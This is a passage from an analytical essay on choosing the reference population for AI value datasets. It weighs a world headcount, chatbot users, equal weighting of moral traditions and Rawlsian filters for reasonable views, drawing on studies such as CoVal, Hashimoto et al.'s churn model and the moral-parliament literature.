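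OpenAI lists seven countries where it doesn't operate: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. About 1.7 billion people live in these countries. Some of them no doubt get around the restriction, but a dataset that mirrored ChatGPT's official users would include nobody living there.

| Group | Share of ChatGPT | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11 to 12.5% of weekly users | about 18% of people |
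| United States | about 13% of messages | about 4% of people |
| Adults under about 26 | nearly half of adults' messages | roughly a sixth of adults |
| The seven countries without service | officially none | about 21% of people |

The age gap is the widest of these differences. The figure for young adults comes from AI Humanist's *More personal, less professional*, a newsletter's account of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, which excluded minors. India's users are younger still. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reports that people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the messages there, and people aged 18 to 34 send about 80%. These are shares of messages, so some of the gap may arise because each young user writes more. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person. A developer who wanted to count each user equally couldn't take the weights from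 such figures.

Chatterji and colleagues found that early users were disproportionately male but that the gap had narrowed dramatically by mid-2025. Vocolife's *ChatGPT Adoption Booms in Early 2026*, a brief summary of OpenAI's data, reports that people with typically feminine names make up over half of the users whose gender can be inferred. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* still finds a gap in India, though it is beginning to close. All these estimates infer gender from first names, which is a crude method and leaves out anyone whose name doesn't suggest a gender.

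Roughly a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, so they have no weight under any version of this baseline. The figures also describe a single company's product. A Chinese developer that matched its own users would collect very different values and could just as fairly call its dataset unbiased.

Differences in age and country matter only if users and non-users disagree. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans and weighted the results to match the census (Anthropic, 2026). About 6% used AI every day both at work and in private life. These heavy users were more often young, male, urban and college-educated than the public, and they worried less about every harm the survey listed. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Yet 74% of the heaviest users wanted government involved in AI, almost the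 same as the public's 71%, and they held nearly the same views as everyone else on what government should do. A sample of heavy users would therefore have understated the public's worries about AI but represented its views on government's role fairly accurately.

The American figures cast doubt on the invented example's assumption that each community's users think like its other members.

### People who are affected but do not use the system

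Baum imagines a self-driving car whose riders sometimes forget to choose a driving mode, so it derives a default from their habits. Because the car learns only from its riders, the neighbours who breathe its exhaust have no say in its speed. Most riders are also neighbours of other riders, and many would give a different answer from the one the car learned from their driving if they were asked, as residents, how fast cars should pass their windows.

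Chatbots also affect people other than their users. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, includes a test request from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The women who would apply for the job have more at stake than the manager, who is the user, but they take no part in the conversation. Participants in the study, who were also outside the conversation, gave a negative average rating to the suggestion that the chatbot should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law.

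In democratic theory, the boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the group that decides. Baum compares his idea of standing to this problem, citing 2005 work on it by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular if "everyone" means the people the decision turns out to affect. For example, people living near a road suffer only if the cars go fast, and whether the cars go fast depends on who has a vote. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone any of the options might affect. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, he thought it would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

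Under this principle, the reference population for a general chatbot, which drafts letters to tenants and writes software for hospitals, is again the world's population, while for the voter tool it is roughly that of one country. The principle must also specify which interests count, since the 240 people in A who want apostates dismissed could say they are affected whenever a neighbour asks a chatbot about leaving the faith.

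A rival answer gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, as residents are subject to a country's laws. Smoke that drifts across a border affects people on the other side, but they are not subject to the laws of the country it came from, so on this view they have no vote on the factory. This view would also leave out the car's neighbours. An ordinary chatbot user, who can close the window and ignore the advice, is hardly subject to the system either. But if a caseworker consults an AI system to decide who receives a disability benefit, the claimant is subject to the outcome even though only the caseworker uses the system.

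Neither principle gives users a say merely because they use the system. Users count to the extent that the system affects them or has power over them, so people who don't use it may count more. Matching the user population is easiest to defend for products that mainly affect the person using them, such as a language tutor or a meal-planning chatbot.

### When dissatisfied users leave

The user base also depends on how the system behaves. Suppose the chatbot in the invented region follows the majority of its users on question 1 and advises everyone to put their career first. Each month, one in ten of the users who disagree stops using it, and nobody else joins or leaves. The 182 users who say yes fall to 164 after a month and to 63 after ten months, while the number who say no stays at 218. A perfect sample of users would show 45.5% yes at the start and 22.5% yes ten months later, even though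 nobody had changed their opinion. If the developer retrained the chatbot on each new sample, the data would seem to support its advice more strongly every time.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave this loop its mathematical form. They had in mind systems such as speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with minority accents. For each group k, the expected number of users in the next round is

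λ_k(next) = λ_k(now) × ν(R_k) + b_k

R_k is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the system serves that group. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developer retrains the system to minimise the average loss over whoever is left.

Even a fair starting point can be unstable. In one of their examples, people in one group want the system to output −1, people in the other want +1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the output. When the groups are equal in size, training settles on 0, and everybody has a loss of 1. Suppose the fraction of each group who stay is e^(−R), where R is the group's loss, so about 37% of each group stays. If chance then gives the second group 51% of the users, the output moves to 0.02. That group's loss falls to 0.96 and the other's rises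 to 1.04, so a slightly larger fraction of the second group stays. Its share of users rises to about 51.1% in the next round and keeps growing. The only other equilibria are those where the system gives one group exactly what it wants.

The outcome depends on why people leave. If most leave for reasons unrelated to how well the system serves them, the steady arrival of newcomers from both groups restores the balance.

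Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a test with human users. They trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English, varying the share of each. They had 1,000 paid workers retype tweets with the help of these systems and say whether they would keep using them. The team used the answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds, because running those rounds with real users would have cost too much.

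Their remedy changes the training objective to ignore every example on which the system already does well enough and put extra weight on the worst ones, so a badly served group gains influence even if the developer doesn't know that the group exists. In the autocomplete test, the share of workers with African-American English tweets who would continue using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85, and their median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Results for workers with the other dialect were only slightly worse. In work done at the same time, which the paper cites, Liu and colleagues found that imposing a fairness rule at each step doesn't guarantee fairness over time.

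This is decent evidence that the loop can happen, but much weaker evidence that it is happening to chatbots. The workers typed in a dialect the team assigned to them, and failing to complete slang annoys people in a different way from giving advice that offends their religion. ChatGPT's gender gap has also narrowed, contrary to the prediction, so new users have evidently outweighed any who left. The loop could still be affecting groups defined by their values, because companies publish usage by age and first name, and those figures might not show a slow loss of devout users.

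### Packing the pool

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is open to abuse because it gives extra weight to dissatisfied users. They concede that attackers who deliberately produce high losses can easily look like a neglected minority.

Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its release in March 2016. Tay's training data may have been fairly representative of the people who chose to talk to it. Microsoft evidently had other people in mind, and Baum describes the company as struggling afterwards with how to give standing to a better mix.

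In a 2024 paper, Baum describes ways to manipulate a system that follows society's values. People can tamper with its design by counting only their allies' values, asking loaded questions or gerrymandering groups as if they were voting districts. They can also leave the design alone and change society itself. In his most extreme example, someone kills everyone with rival views, and a system built to follow all living people would then adopt the killer's values.

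A few thousand new accounts may be enough to change a user base, whereas a headcount of the world is harder to manipulate. Baum warns that if AI systems ever had standing, somebody could mass-produce voters by copying software. A user baseline already has a similar problem, because a developer who counts accounts or messages may include automated ones. People can also exaggerate, for instance by giving the lowest possible rating to every reply they mildly dislike. Social choice theorists proved in the 1970s that, under common conditions, no voting rule removes the incentive for voters to misreport their preferences.

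The company itself may be the most likely manipulator. Baum observes that designers can work out which of the ethically defensible options gives the result they want and then choose it. On question 1, counting users produced 45.5% yes, counting messages 39.5% and counting subscriptions 35%, and a company could find a respectable reason for at least the first two methods. It can also shape the pool of users through prices, bans and the languages it supports. A developer can partly guard against this by publishing its choice of weights before collecting any answers.

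Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include good kinds, such as the campaign for women's suffrage and efforts to help people take part. Telling good manipulation from bad requires a standard that doesn't come from the aggregated values, because manipulation changes those values.

### Whom the companies have asked

AI companies have run several exercises to collect the public's views, and most have sampled neither the companies' users nor the world's population. An early one, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024), gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, acknowledged that these principles overlapped little with its own. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of them in later models.

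OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that the company's systems should reflect the values of "all the people we serve", which sounds like a user baseline. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. About a third lived in the United States, which accounts for about 13% of ChatGPT's messages and 4% of humanity. Each participant read between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four replies to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

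Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training more than the rules. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It lists the small sample, the English requirement and its own choice of requests among the limitations.

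The January 2026 successor, CoVal, uses the same participants. After ranking the replies, they had also rated criteria for a good answer and written some of their own. About 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained after cleaning. Hitzig and colleagues released the full set, including criteria that conflict, and a short version that keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per request. They say the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants, so a developer who trains on it would lose much of the disagreement in the full set.

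To check the criteria, the team brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predict, to some extent, the preferences of people who didn't write them, though 297 recruits are too few to show whether this holds in any particular country.

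Anthropic has asked users and the American public separately about their hopes for AI. The 80,508 users it interviewed all had Claude accounts. Its survey of the public included people who never use AI, although YouGov recruited the respondents from an online panel. Among the users, the most common wish was to do better at work (18.8%), and 9.4% mainly wanted AI to help solve society's problems. Among the public, 48% put curing diseases in their top three hopes. These results can't be compared directly, because the users answered in their own words and the public chose from a list. Still, people who use a chatbot for work are likely to describe what they want from AI in terms of work. Anthropic's *Hard questions* presents both exercises as ways of learning what the public hopes and fears. Neither produced value data in the strict sense, because no participant judged how a model should reply.

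Efforts to reach beyond users can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports on outside teams the company funded to experiment with public consultation. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people tended to approve more of how models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with little access to technology. A company that recruits "the public" online can therefore end up with something close to a sample of its users, and may mistake their approval for everyone's.

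## Giving each moral tradition equal weight

A headcount and a count of users both give larger groups more weight. A developer can instead give every moral tradition the same weight, however many adherents it has. The invented region has three traditions: A's, D's, and the one that B and C share. B and C have 390 people between them, of whom 135 say yes to question 1, so their tradition's figure is 34.6%. With a weight of one third for each tradition, the formula gives

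(80 + 34.6 + 90) / 3 = 68.2% yes

On question 2, 24 of those 390 people say yes, or 6.2%, and the formula gives

(40 + 6.2 + 20) / 3 = 22.1% yes

The headcount gave 62.4% and 26.6%. Community D accounts for much of the difference, because its ten members now have as much weight as Community A's 600.

### Why size might not matter

A moral tradition may have many followers because its teaching is good, or because its armies won, its families were large or its missionaries were well funded. Weighting traditions by number of followers builds in the effects of all these causes. If an empire had lost a decisive war, today's population shares would be different, but the arguments for and against its ethics would be the same.

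The other case for ignoring size treats moral judgements as evidence about what is right, much as thermometer readings are evidence about temperature. A thousand people who learned the same answer from the same teachers resemble a thousand thermometers from one faulty batch. If the errors of any two adherents have a correlation of ρ, then n adherents provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

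independent judges. With ρ at 0.1, the first million adherents are worth just under ten independent judges, and a second million adds less than a ten-thousandth of a judge.

This supports ignoring size but doesn't quite support equal weights. However large n becomes, the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. A tradition whose members argue with one another, with a ρ of 0.1, counts as up to ten judges, while one whose members mostly repeat what they learned, with a ρ of 0.5, counts as at most two. Equal weights follow only if ρ is about the same everywhere and the traditions developed independently, but many borrowed heavily from their neighbours. Size may also be slightly informative, since some people join a tradition because its arguments persuade them.

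The main objection is that fair treatment is owed to people rather than doctrines, because only people can be wronged by receiving too little weight. Under equal weights, each member of D has 60 times the influence of each member of A. A defender could answer that D's members care about the survival of their way of life. That is a reason to protect it, but hardly a reason to give ten people a third of the influence over what a chatbot tells the other 990.

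The objection seems decisive if the contributors decide for the public, which Coyne calls the authority role. But if they supply evidence instead, nobody is voting, so the developer wrongs no one by listening to ten people as closely as to 600.

### From a list to an average

The developer lists k traditions, decides who or what represents each, collects judgements for each on the same questions, and averages the results with a weight of 1/k per tradition.

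The second step can matter as much as the first. Adherents, clergy, texts and scholars may all give different accounts of one tradition. Catholic teaching forbids artificial contraception, for instance, but many Catholics use it. The invented example uses adherents' answers. If the developer instead asked the clergy of the tradition that B and C share, and 90% of them said that adults should support their parents, the regional figure would rise from 68.2% to 86.7% with the same list and weights.

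Each source of a tradition's values has its own weakness. Clergy know the doctrine but have a stake in it. Texts have to be interpreted before they can be applied to new questions, which makes the interpreter the real contributor. Scholars may describe a tradition accurately without holding its values. Only adherents' answers show what people who live by the tradition believe, but some adherents know little of its teaching.

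### Two lists in use

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes a language model answer from several moral perspectives without retraining it. They listed 31 values in five groups.

| Group | Entries | Examples | Weight of each entry if the groups count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic human values | 10 | security, tradition, benevolence | 2.0% |
| Cultural dimensions | 6 | individualism, indulgence | 3.3% |
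| Moral theories | 7 | utilitarianism, Ubuntu, Confucianism | 2.9% |
| AI safety | 4 | fairness, toxicity | 5.0% |
| Non-Western moral constructs | 4 | face, honour, karma, spirituality | 5.0% |

The list mixes values that people can hold within almost any tradition, such as benevolence, with traditions, such as Confucianism, and faults to avoid, such as toxicity. No religion appears under its own name. Anyone trying to represent a Catholic or a Muslim outlook would have to combine entries such as tradition, benevolence and spirituality, which would leave out most of what distinguishes the two.

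For each request, a classifier scores how relevant every value is and picks the top six. The system then writes one comment per value by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with that value, and a second model combines the comments. To find each direction, the team had a language model write pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing the value and one opposing it. The comment for Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, is therefore based on a language model's idea of Ubuntu.

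Including a value on the list doesn't give it equal weight either. If the classifier favoured no value, each would reach the top six for about 19% of inputs. In the tests where the answer should cover as many perspectives as possible, harmfulness reached the top six for 66% of inputs, commonsense morality for 53%, Confucianism for 22% and Ubuntu for 0.7%. Western theories can also rank low. Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, reached the top six for 1.9%.

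The researchers also compared their selection from all 31 values with a fixed set of the ten Schwartz values. On health scenarios, the selection covered more of the benchmark's reference values for four of six models, by at most 2.4 percentage points, and slightly fewer for the other two. These results are hard to interpret because one method uses six comments and the other ten. The benchmark may also be unable to detect what the longer list adds. For a scenario about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies, the reference values are protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law, so an answer would earn little credit for reflecting an Ubuntu perspective well. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in English and that the 31 values may miss culturally specific ones.

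*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes Value Prism, a dataset made by prompting GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation. This method avoids a fixed list, but it doesn't record where each consideration came from. A duty to care for one's parents could be Confucian, Catholic or secular, so a developer would have to relabel the dataset before using it to give those three traditions equal weight. The vocabulary of rights and duties also suits some traditions better than others. Sorensen ran a study with human participants to find out whose values the dataset represents, which is a sensible check, though its findings depend on who took part.

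### Whom developers have invited

AI companies began consulting religious traditions openly in the spring of 2026. Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026) reports that about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders, some from universities and business, spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters in late March. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm. One participant, Brian Patrick Green, said the company had presented the meeting as the first in a series with different religious and philosophical traditions, according to a Washington Post article quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*.

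In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had met religious groups at the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions*, which draws on an Associated Press story, names the organiser as the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Swiss organisation that plans similar events in China, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Gizmodo found no specific religious instructions for the companies in the Associated Press story.

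Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says the company had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It doesn't name the groups. It says Anthropic doesn't aim to align Claude with any one tradition and wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor".

Anthropic describes a search for ideas, although the earlier phrase resembles equal weighting. Green told Scientific American that the company is "looking for what works". After one session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, researchers gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to remind itself of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic hasn't yet established how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much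 from pausing to use the tool. In Coyne's terms, the guests supplied evidence but had no authority, and the company decided the final wording. Business Report (2026) describes Claude's constitution, the 29,000-word document that guides its behaviour, as the work of in-house philosopher Amanda Askell and other employees, who consulted outside experts.

None of these accounts mentions a common set of questions or any weights, so it did not matter whether the Catholics and Protestants at the March meeting represented one tradition or two. That choice would matter a great deal in a dataset that gives traditions equal weight, because counting the two groups separately would increase their combined weight.

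### One tradition or two

Suppose B and C declare themselves separate traditions, or a dispute over ritual splits A or D into two traditions that still agree on both questions. The results change even though nobody's opinion on either question has changed.

| List of traditions | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A; B with C; D | 68.2% | 22.1% |
| B and C separate | 62.5% | 18.8% |
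| A split in two | 71.2% | 26.5% |
| D split in two | 73.7% | 21.5% |

If one of k traditions splits into m parts, its combined weight rises from 1/k to m/(k + m − 1). For example, one of three traditions goes from a third of the weight to half if it splits in two, and to 83% if it splits into ten. In the last row of the table, ten people hold half the region's weight.

Using the smallest or largest possible units doesn't help either. If two people share a tradition only when they agree on every moral question, then probably no two people do, and equal weight for each tradition becomes equal weight for each person. If all of humanity shares one tradition with many branches, its average is again the average over everyone. Both extremes therefore give 62.4% on question 1, the same as the headcount. The baseline gives a distinct result only for the lists in between, and people dispute those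 lists. Philosophers can't settle the dispute with a definition, since they disagree even about what constitutes a moral theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) notes.

### The same problem under moral uncertainty

Philosophers have met this difficulty in asking what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is correct. A simple answer, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one finds most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise welfare, and 10% confident in egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. If this person divides the 90% evenly among ten of utilitarianism's many versions, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. The person must then follow egoism, which they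 think is probably wrong, even when all ten versions of utilitarianism would require the same alternative.

Splitting weakens a view in this case but strengthens a tradition under equal weighting. Both effects occur because the rules depend on how somebody draws the boundaries.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a way to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right, which he had developed with Toby Ord. The person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with the rest. Someone who gives egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but give part of their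 income to a cause that utilitarians consider extremely important.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that adds vertebrates, 10% in one that adds all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. Under the theory she finds most likely, she should choose the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. In a parliament of 100, 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie and ten firmly oppose the clams, but nobody strongly objects to lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, though few would have put it first.

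Bargaining can find a reply that every tradition can accept, whereas averaging their answers gives 68.2%, which is nobody's position. But bargaining would be harder to run with living representatives. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates never discover that the lottery is a fiction, though they concede that members of a real parliament would notice.

Splitting a tradition into smaller ones also doesn't change its total weight in the parliament. Delegates are allotted by credence, and a split only divides the credence the tradition already had, so ninety utilitarian delegates have the same votes whether they sit as one party or as ten parties of nine. Under equal weighting, each new name on the list gets its own share, so splitting a tradition increases its total weight. A developer could weight traditions by credence instead, but would have to decide whose credence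 to use. If the developer used their own, the dataset would reflect their moral opinions. If they claimed no opinion and gave every tradition the same credence, the result would again depend on how the traditions were listed.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a different rule in *Moral Uncertainty*. A person scores every option under each theory, multiplies each score by their credence in that theory, and chooses the option with the highest total. Splitting a theory into versions doesn't matter here either, since ten versions at 9% each that give the same scores add up to one at 90%. But the rule needs a scale on which different theories' scores can be compared, and no method of constructing one is widely accepted. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could also dominate the total even at a tiny credence, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

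Others have tried to define when two theories count as one. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed in 2014 that theories are versions of the same theory only if the person choosing is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, recounts a counterexample from William MacAskill. Someone is almost sure of prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, but unsure how much more. Their credence is split among so many versions of prioritarianism that each has less than utilitarianism. My Favourite Theory therefore requires them to follow utilitarianism, even when every version of prioritarianism recommends something else.

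Gustafsson replies that the example seems troubling for one of two reasons. People may be assuming that one should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule that can lead a person through a series of choices to a result that every theory considers worse. Or they may feel that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. In that case there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can use it. (He rejects My Favourite Theory anyway, on other grounds.)

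The reply doesn't help much with traditions. People's sense of what belongs together may be fairly reliable for versions of a theory that differ in one number, but their feelings about whether to group Sunni with Shia Islam, or Buddhism with the Hindu traditions it grew up among, are part of the dispute.

### Families, resemblance and clones

One remedy is to nest branches within families. Each family gets an equal share and divides it among its branches, so a split in A leaves A with one third and the result at 68.2%. If B and C each receive half of their family's share, the result for question 1 is 70.0%, because C's 90 people now count for as much as B's 300. Someone still has to decide what counts as a family, and that choice changes the weights. Treating VISPA's groups as families would raise karma from 3.2% of the weight to 5% and lower benevolence to 2%, only because psychologists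 wrote a longer list of basic values. A group can also still gain weight by becoming a new family, as a breakaway church would if it called itself a new religion.

Another remedy gives less weight to traditions that resemble others on the list. Two identical halves of A would then count half each. Resemblance is hard to measure, however. If it means the average gap between two communities' answers to the two questions, B and C are 12.5 points apart and A and D are 15 points apart. This measure would treat A and D as near-duplicates almost as much as B and C, even though A and D have no tradition in common. If the answers are evidence, that is a mistake, because agreement between people who reached a view independently should raise confidence in it. Shared history is a better guide than shared answers because it discounts agreement that may not be independent. Applying it would take historians,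 though, and they would often disagree.

Independence of clones, a property from voting theory, does not prevent a tradition from gaining weight by splitting in two. The property concerns near-identical options on a ballot, but a tradition that splits adds a duplicate voter. A voting rule can ignore duplicate options and still count duplicate voters twice. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) call the property relatively uncontroversial. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.)

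The most practical precaution is probably to compute the result under several defensible lists and publish all the results. In the invented example, the result ranges from 62.5% to 73.7% for question 1 and from 18.8% to 26.5% for question 2. The majority answer to each question is the same under all of these lists, so a developer needs to settle on one list only if they train on the proportions.

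### Combining theories and combining people

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish two tasks that equal weighting tends to treat as one. In their example, a content moderation system must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack during the Vietnam War. Moral aggregation combines considerations such as the child's dignity and the picture's historical importance into one evaluation, while social aggregation combines different people's verdicts. When it is unclear which moral theory to use, they suggest weighting each theory's evaluation by how likely the theory is thought to be correct, as MacAskill and colleagues do.

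Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, observe a similar division in philosophy, where one research programme addresses a person's own moral uncertainty and another addresses disagreement among people.

Giving traditions equal weight is hard to justify whether a developer is combining moral theories or people's views. Moral theories should be weighted by how likely each is to be right, and the developer has no reason to expect those likelihoods to be equal. Equal weights are suitable there only when the developer can't tell which theories are more likely to be right. When combining people's views, the developer wants weights that are fair to people, and giving ten people a third of the weight isn't fair. Equal weights would be justified in that case only if traditions themselves, and not just people, were owed fair treatment. They make more sense as a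 rule for deciding whom to listen to first, when the developer doesn't yet know what each tradition would contribute.

Baum and Slavkovik agree with Seth Baum that a developer who combines people's views still has to make moral decisions. Choosing which traditions to list is clearly one of them.

### Dissenters, and people with no tradition or several

A tradition's average reflects disagreement among its adherents only if the developer collects answers from many of them and keeps the proportions. If the developer instead records one official verdict per tradition, the verdict on question 1 is yes for A and D and no for the tradition of B and C, so the result is 66.7% yes. On question 2 every verdict is no, so the result is 0% yes, and the data omit the 240 people in A who want apostates to lose their jobs. Many readers will welcome that omission, but the same rule would also omit a reforming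 minority in a tradition whose majority was intolerant.

Relying on official verdicts also counts dissenters as supporters of views they reject. A woman who disputes her clergy's teaching on marriage still counts among the adherents who make the tradition worth consulting. This is easier to avoid in traditions that record their own disputes, as the Talmud does with minority opinions in Jewish law. A developer could take several positions from such a source and divide the tradition's weight among them.

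People who belong to no tradition are harder to place. Suppose 100 of the 120 people in A who say no to question 1 have left the faith. Among the 500 who remain, 480 say yes, or 96%. If the developer leaves out the 100, the equally weighted yes share on question 1 rises to 73.5%. If the developer adds "none" as a fourth tradition, it falls to 55.2%. The first choice ignores the people whose jobs are at stake in question 2, and the second treats convinced humanists, lapsed believers and people who have thought little about the matter as though they shared a body of teaching.

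Other people belong to more than one tradition. Many Japanese take part in both Shinto and Buddhist rites, and children of mixed marriages may keep the customs of both parents. Counting such a person once in each tradition counts them twice, and dividing their weight between the two requires a judgement about how much they belong to each. Equal weights also give a person more influence through the smaller tradition. Someone who belongs to both A and D has about 60 times as much influence through D as through A, so people with a distant connection to a tiny tradition would have a strong reason to declare it.

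## Admitting only reasonable views

Data drawn from the world's population, a system's users or a list of moral traditions reflect the values found there, whether good or bad. A dataset that accurately represents the invented region therefore includes the views of the 266 people who want employers to dismiss anyone who leaves the community's faith. Better sampling would only make their share of the dataset more accurate.

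Many people in real populations also support unequal treatment. In Pew's 2010 survey, for example, most respondents in India and China agreed that men should have more right to scarce jobs than women. Averaging can't remove a view that common. Baum observes that combining a crowd's views offsets people's moral flaws only if most people are decent, and he cites Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences".

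The fourth baseline leaves out unreasonable views. PLURAL turned survey answers into training data and kept every view. A more selective developer needs a test that separates intolerant answers from merely unpopular ones, and must decide what to remove when an answer fails.

### Rawls's test

The best-known test comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about constitutions. *Politicizing Political Liberalism* (Badano and Nuti, 2024) explains how it works. Rawls starts from the fact that people who are free to think for themselves disagree about religion, morality and how to live. Ignorance and bad faith explain only some of this disagreement. Moral concepts are also vague, the evidence is complicated, both sides often have good arguments, and people's experiences lead them to weigh those arguments differently. Rawls called these the burdens of judgement. Someone who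 nursed a dying father and someone whose sister gave up a career in medicine to nurse theirs may never agree on question 1, about supporting parents at the cost of a career, though neither is stupid or selfish.

A reasonable person, in Rawls's sense, offers others terms of cooperation that they could accept as free and equal citizens, and keeps to those terms if others do. Such a person also accepts the burdens of judgement, and so doesn't expect basic laws to rest on a religion or philosophy that other reasonable people don't share. Being reasonable in this sense has little to do with logic. A man could argue for a caste system without contradicting himself and still be unreasonable, because he doesn't treat the lower castes as his equals.

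Reasonable people can support the same basic institutions for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person may defend religious freedom because they believe God wants sincere worship, and another because persecution causes misery. Rawls thought every conception of justice within this consensus would guarantee basic rights and opportunities, give them special priority, and provide everyone with enough means to use them.

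Both answers to question 1 pass the test. A yes to question 2, about the dismissals, normally fails, because a woman who has left the faith could hardly accept losing her livelihood as a fair term of cooperation. But a man who thinks she has committed a terrible sin, and prays every day for her return, is reasonable as long as he doesn't want anyone to punish her. Someone who answered yes with priests in mind may also be reasonable, since a church can hardly keep a priest who no longer believes, but his answer looks the same in the data as that of a man who would dismiss a baker for leaving the faith.

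The test also leaves some bitter disagreements in the data, so a developer could not use it to remove all controversy. Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of Rawls's approach, considers a range of positions on abortion reasonable, according to *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, a critique of his work.

### Gabriel's application to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI. He argues that facts about what people do or believe can't settle what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken. If a system learns from human behaviour, someone must therefore decide whose, and Gabriel asks whether to exclude people who are "manifestly unethical" or unreasonable.

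Gabriel doesn't think programming in the true morality would solve the problem. Even if a philosopher discovered it, evidence and argument wouldn't convince everyone, so the philosopher would be imposing it on the rest. He makes the same objection to the parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty. A person who divides the seats according to their own confidence in each theory still has to persuade people who would divide them differently.

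Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moralities could all accept. People might already agree on some, and he considers human rights a promising candidate. Another method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone behind the veil wouldn't know whether she would grow up to enforce the faith or to leave it, so she would have a strong reason to reject the dismissals. Gabriel also considers voting and other ways of combining individual views.

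These methods produce principles for governing a system. It doesn't follow that the data should exclude people who reject those principles, so a developer could accept Gabriel's whole argument and still interview everyone.

People may also agree less about principles for AI than they seem to. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but that people interpreted these principles very differently. Private companies produced the largest share of the documents, while Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of a consensus.

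### Other places to draw the line

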